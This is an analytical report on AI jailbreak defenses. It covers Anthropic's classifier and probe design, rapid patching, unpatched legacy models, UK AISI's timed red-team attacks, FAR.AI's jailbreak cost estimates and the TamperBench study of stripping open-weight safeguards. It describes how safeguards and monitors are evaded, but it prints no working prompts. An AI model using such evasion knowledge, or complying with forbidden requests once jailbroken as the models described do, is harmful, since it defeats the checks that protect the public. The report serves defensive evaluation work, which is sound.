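In some ways, the participants' task was easier than a real attacker's. An automatic grader showed them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. The safeguards report estimates that each of the four winners needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. On seven of the eight questions, the answers they got were less detailed than an unguarded model's, possibly because participants moved on as soon as they passed.

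Anthropic then tried the rapid response method on its own classifiers. It divided about 16,000 prompts from red-teaming by invited participants into an earlier and a later half, retrained a classifier on generated variants of the earlier half, and tested it on the later half. The attackers' success rate fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, though deploying it could add days. Retraining also raised the false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

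This is the most direct measurement of what retraining gains, because the test attacks came later than the ones used in training. It shows that attackers repeat themselves, so a patch for this month's attacks will stop many of next month's. But the people who wrote the test attacks were targeting the old classifier, so the result doesn't show how long a determined person would need to get past the retrained one.

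On the strength of such results, Anthropic predicted in May 2025 that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on no more than one day in five to ten. Whether this holds depends on how quickly the company hears of them. If each one stays open for 5 days, a new one could appear every 25 to 50 days without breaking the prediction. If Anthropic needs another 20 days to learn of each, there could be only one every 125 to 250 days. (Both durations are invented, and the calculation assumes that the open periods don't overlap.)

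Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for outsiders to report jailbreaks. To report a weapons-related jailbreak, a researcher must be accepted into the company's program, sign a confidentiality agreement and submit work for grading against criteria they can't see. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release, and finds that even with those contacts, companies dispute how serious a flaw is, set their own schedule for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act.

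### A classifier that reads both sides

Government testers in the US and UK attacked successive versions of the classifiers before and after deployment. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several of the flaws they found. Anthropic patched some of these individually, but one universal jailbreak revealed a broader weakness, so the company rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards instead of blocking only that technique.

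Requests and answers had separate classifiers, and the one for answers could miss harmful content because it did not have the request as input. For example, the answer "the second one, for ten minutes" could be about a cake or a nerve agent. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced both with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer against the request as the model writes. In tests, red-teamers found serious jailbreaks about half as often per attempt as with the older pair. However, the exchange classifier took 50 percent more compute to run, mainly because a larger model now had to check every answer.

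To reduce the computation required, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of the main one. It is about a third of the size and screens all traffic, passing on roughly the most suspicious tenth. The main classifier rechecks those exchanges, so users usually don't notice the first stage's false alarms, and Anthropic can set that stage to flag almost anything doubtful. Together with a more efficient main classifier, this reduced computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone. The first stage accounted for about 77 percent of the remaining computation because it screened every exchange.

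The last change replaced the first stage with something almost free. While a language model writes, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations, and normally discards them after use. A linear probe takes these numbers, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results:

probe score = (weight 1 × activation 1) + (weight 2 × activation 2) + … + constant

A high score means that the model's internal activations resemble those it produces during harmful exchanges. The probe needs little extra computation because the model has already produced these activations. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's Gemma 3 models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

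A single odd word can produce a high score, so the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens. The training labels marked only whole exchanges as harmful or harmless. If two answers began with the same harmless paragraph and only one turned dangerous later, ordinary training would push the probe's score for that paragraph toward 50 percent, because half of the examples containing it would be labeled harmful. The researchers instead gave most weight during training to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe could still rate the opening as harmless.

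In the finished system, the probe screens everything and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger exchange classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds about 1 percent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, whereas the 2025 version added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model it guarded.

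### Reading the 2026 numbers

Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the finished system and found one high-risk vulnerability. Cunningham and colleagues define this as a technique that gets answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They compared four versions of the defense, including their own rebuilt copy of the first generation. The table's last column converts each version's refusal rate into requests blocked out of ten million.

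| Version | High-risk findings | Attempts | Findings per thousand attempts | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Blocked per ten million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100 | 7,300 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 | 3,800 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 28 | 3,600 |
| Finished system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 5,000 |

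One finding in 198,000 attempts is 0.005 per thousand (1 ÷ 198). This rate measures how often red-teamers' attempts led to a new working technique, not the chance that an attack succeeds. Most of the attempts were failed steps toward a better one, and whoever has the one successful technique can expect answers to most of the questions. If that person publishes it, others can use it without repeating the search.

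The counts are also small. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 findings on average, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none. The researchers also changed some of the questions, the rewards and the model being guarded between rounds. The finished system is probably harder to break than the first generation, but the red-teaming results aren't enough to establish by how much. The UK AI Security Institute's separate measurements, which include a 40-fold rise in attack time, are more direct evidence on that question.

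None of the red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for the finished system. They had found four for the rebuilt first generation, which took 27 hours each on average, and one for the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. Participants in the bounty program didn't find a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version either, but experts working outside the program found some, with considerable effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published an automated attack that got past deployed classifiers but set off many flags along the way. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al.) therefore recommends monitoring across many requests as well as checking each one.

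Anthropic presents the finished system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop from the 0.38 percent of 2025. But most of that drop came before the new design, since the rebuilt first generation had already reached 0.073 percent. The finished system also has a higher refusal rate than the two versions just before it. The 2025 and finished-system figures were measured differently, too. The 0.38 is an increase over an unguarded model in a small sample, while the 0.05 is the share of all requests that the system flagged in a month of real traffic, which may include some that it was right to flag.

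A low refusal rate doesn't carry over to the next model. As a model becomes more capable, the host may decide to block more. Anthropic says Fable 5.1, a later version of Fable 5, has a wider safety margin because it is better at hacking. Its classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5.

### Better design or quicker response

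The largest gain in the series came from adding a well-designed layer outside the model, which cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. A host that never patched anything would have had this protection from the first day. The reductions in compute also came from design, and they affect safety because a classifier that uses less compute is easier to justify running on all traffic.

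Retraining on observed attacks produced the other large reductions, from 11 percent to 0.53 percent on Anthropic's own data and by factors of 15 to 240 in the Rapid Response experiment. These figures can't be multiplied by the gain from design, because they come from different attacks and systems. They also cover only the period just after a patch, before attackers had time to adjust. The Fable 5 patch is another example of retraining on observed attacks.

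The exchange classifier falls under both headings. Anthropic learned from known attacks where the old design was weak, and replaced it with one that also covers attacks nobody has tried. A redesign like this probably matters more over several years than quick patches do, because it removes a whole class of flaws at once, but it is slower. The public demo ended in February 2025, and the paper on the new system appeared in January 2026. In the meantime, a host needs quick patches to close individual holes. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still lists rapid response as a separate measure from the classifiers.

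Hosting also lets a developer add a better safeguard to a model already in use, and the safeguard then applies to every user, including those who would rather not have it. Anthropic tested the finished system on a month of live traffic to one such model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Even the best classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's biological weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, mostly through outside vendors, and Anthropic acknowledged that one of these vendors could probably have hired a malicious person. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so there were no logs for the usual reviews.

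Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations, and the model marked 1,197 as high-risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. The gap had lasted for eleven months, while Anthropic was improving the same classifiers elsewhere. A smaller fault of this kind had appeared in the 2024 prototype, where one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The cause was a programming error that let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had triggered a stop.

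### The same classifier with open weights

If a developer released a classifier like this with a model's weights, anyone running the model privately could leave it out, like any other safeguard outside the model. This applies to the probe as well as the larger classifier, because the probe only reads the model's activations and the model writes equally well without it.

The classifier would still be useful to companies that run open-weight models for other people, and they could retrain it themselves. In the Rapid Response experiment, the filter and two of the three guarded models were open-weight, and the method worked without any help from the models' developers. Access to the weights even helps, because training a probe requires the model's activations, which an ordinary API does not provide. At an extra cost of around 1 percent, a small operator could afford the screening too.

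Unlike Anthropic, such an operator would face attackers who could practice on their own copy of the published classifier, where nobody else would see their failed attempts being flagged. A technique perfected this way might then work immediately against every company that uses the classifier as published. Operators could reduce this risk by retraining their copies on private data and keeping the retrained versions private, which would make their defense much like a host's.

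## Claude Opus 4.6 and other hosted flaws left open

The ability to patch a model protects people only if the host uses it and the patch lasts. In the second half of 2026, two independent researchers described flaws in Claude that could still be exploited. Newer versions already resisted one flaw, and Anthropic had marked the other as resolved.

### An old version still on sale

Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026), an August article from a French technology site, describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 complied with all ten direct requests for explicit sexual content, which Anthropic's rules forbid. The article doesn't name the testers. Ten requests is a small sample, but it is enough to show that the model seldom refused. A model that complied 74 percent of the time would comply with all ten requests in only about one in twenty such tests.

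A UK researcher had also developed a jailbreak for the same purpose, which worked in five separate tests. In another scenario, the model refused at first but complied once the researcher applied the jailbreak. Versions from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 resisted it, but Anthropic still offered Opus 4.6, Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5 through its API. Two of the three were also available on Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms.

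People were still using these older models heavily. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, counted about 1.17 million requests to Opus 4.6 on one day in August. They totaled 46 billion tokens, or about 39,000 per request, which suggests long documents or coding work more than casual chat. Haiku 4.5 reached 5 million requests on its busiest day that month. These counts leave out traffic sent directly to Anthropic or through the big cloud platforms, so they don't show what share of all Claude use ran on older versions.

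Anthropic had said in July that prohibited content ranges from benign to harmful, and that for the mildest cases it sometimes only increases monitoring. It puts sexual and romantic uses at less than 0.1 percent of conversations, based on research it published in 2025. It also argues that a case like this doesn't prove that similar weaknesses exist in more dangerous areas such as hacking and biology.

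That last argument is sound because Anthropic relies mainly on separate classifiers to prevent the most dangerous misuse, as SecurityWeek reported during the dispute over Fable 5. Opus 4.6's failure to refuse sexual requests is therefore weak evidence about its protection against weapons misuse.

The low share of sexual conversations is less reassuring because it is an average over all users and doesn't show what happens among minors. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, but in a 2025 Pew survey, 3 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had used Claude. Begeek adds that an easy jailbreak could cause legal trouble under a new Colorado law on explicit content and minors.

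According to *Claude Opus 4.6* (Dubach, 2026), Opus 4.6 was still available as a legacy model on November 7, and Anthropic listed February 5, 2027 as its earliest retirement date. Unless Anthropic patches the model or retires it sooner, the flaw will remain open until at least 165 days after the press reported it. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 under a government order after only three days of availability, because of a jailbreak that may have been minor.

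### A jailbreak marked as resolved

The second case comes from Dave Kuszmar, who wrote about jailbreaks in *IEEE Spectrum* in July. Ainauten's *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, a summary of the article, reports that his techniques worked on nearly all major language models. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) counts seven techniques, which got models to explain how to make firebombs and methamphetamine and to give advice on enriching uranium. Two worked on Claude, and Kuszmar reported them to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved.

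A few days before Anthropic's first public share sale, Kuszmar retested one of the two, a jailbreak he calls Inception. He says exactly the same prompts still worked and that Anthropic did not answer his reports. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) dates the share sale to November 19, which puts his retest in the middle of that month.

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University collects reports of software flaws and passes them to the companies affected. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) credits Kuszmar with the Inception jailbreak and lists eight affected services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

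| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 6, 2025 | The center notifies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others |
| March 27, 2025 | DeepSeek replies that this is a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture |
| April 25, 2025 | The center publishes its notice |
| July 2026 | Kuszmar describes his jailbreaks in IEEE Spectrum |
| Mid-November 2026 | Kuszmar retests Inception on Claude and reports that it works |

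The notice states that various vendors had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but doesn't name the vendors or date the changes. It lists Anthropic's status as unknown and includes no statement from the company. It confirms that the center told Anthropic about Inception about 20 months before the retest, but doesn't confirm that Anthropic fixed the flaw.

The claim that the jailbreak worked again rests on Kuszmar's own test, and several explanations would fit his result. Anthropic may have closed the report without an effective patch. It may have patched one model and later replaced it with another trained without the same protection. Or the patch may have made the jailbreak less reliable without stopping it. Language models vary in how they answer the same prompt, so if a patch cut the success rate to 5 percent, someone who tried 20 times would still have a 64 percent chance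 of at least one success. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to run the prompts many times on each version.

Kuszmar argues that even the most basic blocklist would have caught his prompts. This is true if they were reused word for word, and such a list would have required almost no resources. But an attacker could get past it by rewording the prompts, so it would have improved the retest result more than the defense.

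### Why hosts leave flaws open

Many customers want a model that doesn't change. A company that builds software on a model writes and tests its instructions for that version, and an update can change the answers or break the format the software expects. Hosts therefore sell fixed versions alongside their newest ones. Customers don't seem to stay on Opus 4.6 to save money. Dubach lists the newer Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, while Opus 4.6 cost $5 and $25 at launch. Unless Anthropic has since cut the older model's price, these customers pay 25 percent more, presumably because switching would cost even more.

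This explains why Anthropic would avoid retraining Opus 4.6, but not why explicit content got through. A host can put a new classifier in front of an old model without changing the model, as Anthropic did when it tested its latest classifiers on traffic to Sonnet 4.5. Most customers would notice no difference. Anthropic's remark that it may monitor the mildest violations without blocking them suggests it didn't consider this content serious enough to block.

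Retraining the model is more expensive because the host has to produce examples, pay for computing and repeat its safety tests. Further training can also weaken what a model learned earlier, so a patch for one jailbreak may reopen another. To rule this out, the host would need to retest its old fixes after every change. If a host hypothetically had 50 known flaws and 8 versions on sale, a full check would take 400 tests, each with many attempts.

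A patch can also block legitimate work, as the Fable 5 patch did with routine coding. A filter for sexual content would similarly block some novels, medical questions and sex education. Customers who get too many refusals can move to a competitor, so a strict filter hurts the host's business immediately, while most of the harm from a loose one falls on other people.

Reports of less serious flaws also have to wait behind more urgent ones. The CERT Coordination Center rated Inception and the second jailbreak in its notice low in severity on their own, but warned that a motivated attacker could use them for phishing emails or malware. The researcher who reported the sexual content contacted both Anthropic's bug bounty program and its user safety team, and reportedly got only automatic replies. The company pays for universal jailbreaks, and its severity scale covers only hacking, so his report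 probably didn't fit either process. It makes sense to fix the most dangerous flaws first, but if urgent reports keep arriving, companies may never get to minor ones that have no deadline.

### Old hosted versions and old downloads

In August 2026, getting explicit text from Opus 4.6 was about as easy as getting it from an open-weight model without refusals. Anthropic could update its safeguards but had not done so effectively for this content, so they worked no better than if they had never been changed after launch. The main remaining advantages of hosting were that users still couldn't get the weights and that the classifiers for more dangerous subjects kept running.

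Anthropic can still filter or retire Opus 4.6, but nobody can recall old weights that people have already downloaded. Retiring a hosted version also ends access to flaws the host never knew about, even if the host only wanted to free up hardware.

DeepSeek runs a chat service and also publishes weights. If it changed its service to stop Inception, the change would protect the service's users but would not affect the copies of R1 that other people run.

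Leaving old hosted versions unpatched matters most for harms that don't depend on the latest capabilities. An older model works just as well for writing explicit text or simple phishing emails. An attacker who wants to find unknown software vulnerabilities, however, needs the most capable model available, and hosts usually concentrate their safeguards on that model.

### Measuring how well a host responds

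Three measurements would show whether a host that says it can patch within days does so in practice, though each can mislead when read alone.

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from report to fix | Days from the first report until the fix is running, with unfixed reports included | An average over fixed flaws leaves out the ones that the host never fixed |
| Durability | Share of fixes that still hold months later, against the original prompts and reworded ones | A blocklist passes a test that uses only the original wording |
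| Coverage | Share of traffic that goes to versions with the fix | Attackers can choose a version without it |

Suppose a host receives 20 valid reports in a year. It fixes 16 of the flaws, typically within 6 days, and leaves 4 open. When outsiders retest the 16 fixes six months later, 12 still hold, which is 60 percent of the flaws reported. The host applied its fixes only to current versions, which receive 70 percent of the traffic:

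share of reported flaws closed for the average request = 0.60 × 0.70 = 42%

This host could truthfully advertise a typical fix time of 6 days, although more than half of the reported flaws remain open for the average request. (The numbers are invented.)

The 42 percent figure applies to ordinary users, who don't choose a version for its weaknesses, such as a teenager who comes across explicit content in an app built on an old model. A deliberate attacker will look for the weakest version on sale that is capable enough for the task. If an old version is capable enough, none of the 12 lasting fixes hinders the attacker. A host should therefore also publish which versions lack each fix and when it plans to retire them.

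Parts of such a record are already public. Anthropic announced when the Fable 5 patch took effect and what share of attempts with the reported technique it blocked, so the speed and initial effectiveness of the fix are known for one flaw. Anthropic's retirement dates show how long an old version is likely to remain on sale, and OpenRouter's counts partly show how many people still use one. The CERT notice on Inception records when each company heard of the flaw. If a notice like this also gave the date of each fix and the latest retest result, it would have shown whether Inception had come back or had never gone away.

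## The UK AI Security Institute's timed attacks

Patching a jailbreak quickly does little for a host if attackers can find another in minutes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long it takes to find one. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. AISI's red team found a universal jailbreak for every system it attacked, taking from about 10 minutes to over 7 hours.

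### How AISI times an attack

The red-teamers pose as attackers and look for a technique that reliably gets the model to give answers the developer's rules forbid. Those answers have to be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Davies (2025) explains in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the team's work, that a universal jailbreak has to support a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model, so one alarming answer doesn't count.

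The attackers are specialists who do this work every day. For tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI describes a team with skills in both red-teaming and biosecurity. It gave them help that a real attacker wouldn't have:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
- versions of its models with some guardrails removed
- its internal rules on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations

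OpenAI also switched off some safeguards and enforcement during the tests so the team could probe one part of the defense at a time. AISI doesn't report which of these advantages its experts had in each timed attack.

Someone without this skill and access would usually need longer, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer. The measure covers only the search for a jailbreak, so it leaves out attackers who copy a published technique and whatever happens after a jailbreak is found. AISI cautions that its success rates show whether a model complied, not whether a novice could use the answers.

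### Attack times in 2024 and 2025

AISI published four comparisons. The table combines its figures with one that Davies gave in the talk, the 5 hours for the better-protected developer.

| What AISI compared | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, both attacked for help with biological misuse | 10 minutes (earlier model) | Over 7 hours (later model) | About 40 |
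| Recent models from two developers, both attacked for help with biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours | 10 |
| Two kinds of request to the same model | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) | 30 |
| Open-weight and well-defended hosted models | 20 minutes (open-weight) | 5 hours (hosted) | 15 |

In the comparison that produced the 40-fold increase, the experts broke the earlier model with a publicly known technique that worked on 98 percent of requests. For the later model, they had to develop a new and more complex attack, which worked on 89 percent. AISI attributes such progress to better refusal training, extra layers such as Anthropic's classifiers, and developers' greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

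AISI doesn't name the two models in the first row or say whether they came from the same company. If they didn't, part of the 40-fold increase may be a difference between the companies that already existed six months earlier. The second row shows a tenfold difference between developers at about the same time.

The gap between kinds of request is nearly as large. A host may build a monitor for only one danger and rely on the model's own refusals for other subjects. Biological weapons are also easier to guard against than many other dangers because fewer harmless requests resemble the harmful ones. Even in a well-guarded subject, AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

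More capable models are not much harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition it ran with the company Gray Swan AI. The R² was 0.097, so capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance. Davies notes that the trend was slightly positive, but far too weak to explain a 40-fold increase. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the separate monitor checking it is too weak to follow the conversation.

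### What the 15-fold gap compares

A summary published with Davies's talk states as a general finding that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, which is broader than what AISI measured. The figure of 15 is 5 hours divided by 20 minutes. AISI's own chart describes the gap between open-weight and hosted models only as more than tenfold.

The hosted models in the comparison are well defended. AISI adds that open-weight models took about as long to break as hosted models from less careful developers, or as well-defended models attacked on less protected subjects. It doesn't say which models it compared, how capable they were, or whether the experts spent the 20 minutes on prompts or on changing the weights.

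The table allows a rough division of the gap. The weaker of the two developers' hosted models lasted 30 minutes, which is 1.5 times as long as the open-weight figure, and the stronger one lasted 10 times as long as the weaker:

5 hours ÷ 20 minutes = (30 minutes ÷ 20 minutes) × (5 hours ÷ 30 minutes) = 1.5 × 10 = 15

These figures come from different models, so the factors are only rough. They suggest that withholding the weights did little by itself to slow the search for a jailbreak, and that most of the 15-fold gap came from how much a developer had invested in its defenses. Much of that investment goes into layers outside the model, which don't protect a downloaded copy.

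Two models can take equally long to break but differ in how long the break lasts. Someone who has removed the refusals from downloaded weights doesn't have to do it again, though the effort this takes varies widely between models.

### Results from 2026

By late October 2026, AISI had not published a second edition of its trends report. Its more recent results each cover a single model, and most come from attempts to make the model help with hacking.

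*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Star, reported in May that the institute's team had recently got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. In June, the team's jailbreaks for Fable 5 took from a few hours to about two days.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives the fullest account. AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds, with AISI reporting jailbreaks and OpenAI strengthening the system in response. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some of them let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, apparently without making it less skilled. AISI's experts could read the exact wording of OpenAI's rules and see immediately how its classifiers labeled each attempt. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks that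 AISI had reported by launch, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

In 2026, AISI's experts could still break the best-defended hosted models, but it took them hours or days. This is probably an improvement for hacking requests. In the 2025 report, AISI got requests outside biology through a well-defended model in 10 minutes, although it didn't say which subjects it had tried. OpenAI says it has strengthened its hacking safeguards with each launch since February 2026, when it first released a model it rated as highly capable at hacking.

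Protection still seems stronger for biology than for hacking. On deliberately difficult test sets, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8 percent of dangerous biology examples and 80.6 percent of dangerous hacking examples, though the two sets may not be equally hard.

### The limits of expert hours

Davies calls attack time a rough measure and says the team is working on better ones. One problem is luck. AISI gives a single time for each model in its comparisons, without a range. Suppose that two models are equally hard to break, and that in every minute of searching the experts have the same small chance of success. Then luck alone will sometimes produce a large gap:

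chance that one search takes at least k times as long as the other = 2 ÷ (k + 1)

A gap of at least 15 times would appear in one pair in eight (2/16), and a gap of at least 40 times in about one pair in twenty (2/41). Other evidence supports the 40-fold result, since a public technique was enough for the earlier model but the later one required a new attack. AISI gives no such detail for the 15-fold gap, so the direction of that gap is more reliable than its exact size.

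The experts also improve with practice. Davies says that whenever developers made progress, the red team came up with more sophisticated attacks. If a 2026 model takes as long to break as a 2025 model did, its safeguards are probably stronger, because a more experienced team is attacking them.

Automation makes attack times harder to interpret. An automated attack like the one AISI published in February 2026 may take little of an expert's time but need a great many attempts, which cost money and may attract the host's attention.

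The nonprofit FAR.AI measures the cost of finding a jailbreak in dollars instead. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers built a toolkit that automatically recombines known jailbreak techniques, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four hosted models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, and calculated how much an attacker using the toolkit would need to spend to find one.

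| Hosted model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 across all subjects tested, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) and GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found, more than $14,000 if one exists |

This confirms AISI's finding that developers differ widely, and the gap is much larger than tenfold. Some of the successful attacks used parts that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes.

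AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours, while FAR.AI's toolkit found none. OpenAI's fixes before launch may explain some of the difference. The rest is probably because AISI's experts had inside information and could invent techniques, while the toolkit only recombined known ones. FAR.AI says its prices are based on a low-effort attacker, and that for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. A high price on the leaderboard is therefore good evidence that a model resists casual misuse, but weaker evidence that it resists a skilled group.

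### Stronger releases and live patches

The 40-fold increase was between two model releases, so it mainly reflects the work developers put into safeguards before launch. The later model would have had the same seven hours of protection on its first day even if its developer had never updated it afterwards. To measure live patching, AISI would have had to attack one model, wait for a patch and attack it again.

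It might not have kept that protection for long. The experts needed only 10 minutes with the earlier model because they could use a technique that was already public. Before the technique was public, that model might have taken hours too. If its developer had blocked the technique, the experts would have needed another one. The 40-fold gap may therefore be partly due to a known flaw being left open, though AISI's figures aren't enough to separate this from the effect of better design.

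The rounds of testing on GPT-5.6 come closer to a test of patching, though most of the work took place before launch. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours in an automated search for universal jailbreaks and tried the best one on a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6 percent it solved without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10 percent, and it succeeded on none after further fixes.

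So OpenAI could completely block a particular attack, but AISI's experts kept finding others. For the next model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested the jailbreaks from earlier rounds to make sure they were still blocked. Such testing protects against people who copy old techniques, but it can't measure how quickly an expert would find a new one.

### Whether seven hours is a lot

Seven hours is one specialist's working day, which is very little time for a determined group compared with the weeks or months that a weapons project would take. The group can then use the jailbreak until the host finds and fixes it. Davies thinks developers are far from solving the problem against dedicated adversaries, and expects attacks to become more complex as defenses improve.

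An attacker probing a model through an API works on the host's servers, where failed attempts can expose the account. According to OpenAI, accounts that reach certain risk thresholds may get a closer automated review and sometimes a human one, and the company can suspend them. In an invented case where each hour of probing carries a 10 percent chance of losing the account, an attacker would finish a 10-minute search without losing it 98 percent of the time, but a 7-hour search only 48 percent of the time (0.9⁷). The attacker could open another account and continue with what they had learned, so a ban would delay the search but not force them to start over. AISI's times don't include these delays where the host has switched enforcement off.

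Patches can also make the attacker repeat the search for a jailbreak. Suppose a project needs a model's help for 60 days, and the host closes each jailbreak 10 days after the attacker finds it. The attacker then needs six jailbreaks. The table uses AISI's figure of 5 hours and 20 minutes for the first search, and the other numbers are invented.

| Case | Total search time | Compared with open weights |
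|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, broken once | 20 minutes | 1 |
| Hosted model, never patched | 5 hours | 15 times |
| Hosted model, each later search takes 30 minutes | 7.5 hours | 22.5 times |
| Hosted model, each later search takes 5 hours | 30 hours | 90 times |

Patching adds only 2.5 hours to the attacker's work if a small change to the old technique gets past each patch, but 25 hours if the attacker has to start from nothing each time. AISI expected to find similar jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which suggests the lower figure for experts, but the system card doesn't give separate times for the later rounds. A patch can shut out people who rely on published techniques until someone publishes another.

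AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay the point at which a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives society time to prepare, though it doesn't expect them to stop all misuse. The delay also depends on how soon a less protected model catches up. In July 2026, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading hosted models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

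## Twenty-one open-weight models: what it costs to remove their safeguards

An attacker who tampers with released weights needs to succeed only once. In August 2026, the University of Waterloo announced that researchers had defeated the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested (*Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’*).

The announcement was about *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study that Waterloo led with FAR.AI. The 21 models in the study are small, with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, compared with about 117 billion in gpt-oss-120b, though the university calls them leading models. Five are versions of one Llama 3 model, each with a different defense added. The others are Llama models from Meta, Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and models from the French company Mistral.

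### What tampering did to the models

The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on each model. Two train the model further on harmless data, as a company might when adapting it to its business, which can weaken refusals by accident. Six train it on harmful data. The last leaves the weights unchanged and disturbs the model's internal activations while it runs.

The researchers scored each altered model's answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on whether it answered and how specific and convincing the answers were. A score of 0.74 doesn't mean that the model complied with 74 percent of requests. They measured ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. An attack counted only if the model kept at least nine-tenths of its original MMLU-Pro score, so a model that started at 45 percent had to score at least 40.5 percent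 afterward.

Without this condition, the results would exaggerate the danger. When the researchers maximized the harm score alone, one form of training cut Qwen3-8B's ability score from 59 to 18 percent. Such a model may comply with almost any request, but it would be little help with a difficult project.

Even with the condition, at least one attack raised every model's harm score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective kind of tampering averaged 0.84 across the 21 models, but two simpler kinds averaged 0.82 and 0.81, so an attacker would gain little from knowing which is best. Training on harmless data also weakened safeguards, and the undefended Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights averaged 0.35 afterwards.

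These results are worst cases. The researchers tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, or 360 attempts per model, and reported the most harmful result that met the ability condition. Someone who tried only once would often do worse, but an attacker with the weights can keep trying in private, so the worst case is a fair estimate of what a persistent attacker could achieve.

Size offered no protection in the few larger models that the researchers tested. The same attack brought a Llama with 8 billion weights to a score of 0.83 and one with 70 billion to 0.93. For Qwen, the score was 0.81 with 8 billion weights and 0.86 with 32 billion.

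A developer's ordinary safety training made no consistent difference either. After tampering, Qwen models with this training scored somewhat lower than the raw versions, while Llama models with it scored somewhat higher. The trained and raw Llama models refused about equally often after tampering, but the trained ones wrote better answers.

Sirisha Rambhatla, who directs the University of Waterloo laboratory behind the study, calls open-weight models essential to research and accountability in the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. She doesn't conclude that developers should stop publishing weights, and she adds that the weaknesses may not be unique to open-weight models.

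### Training a model to resist tampering

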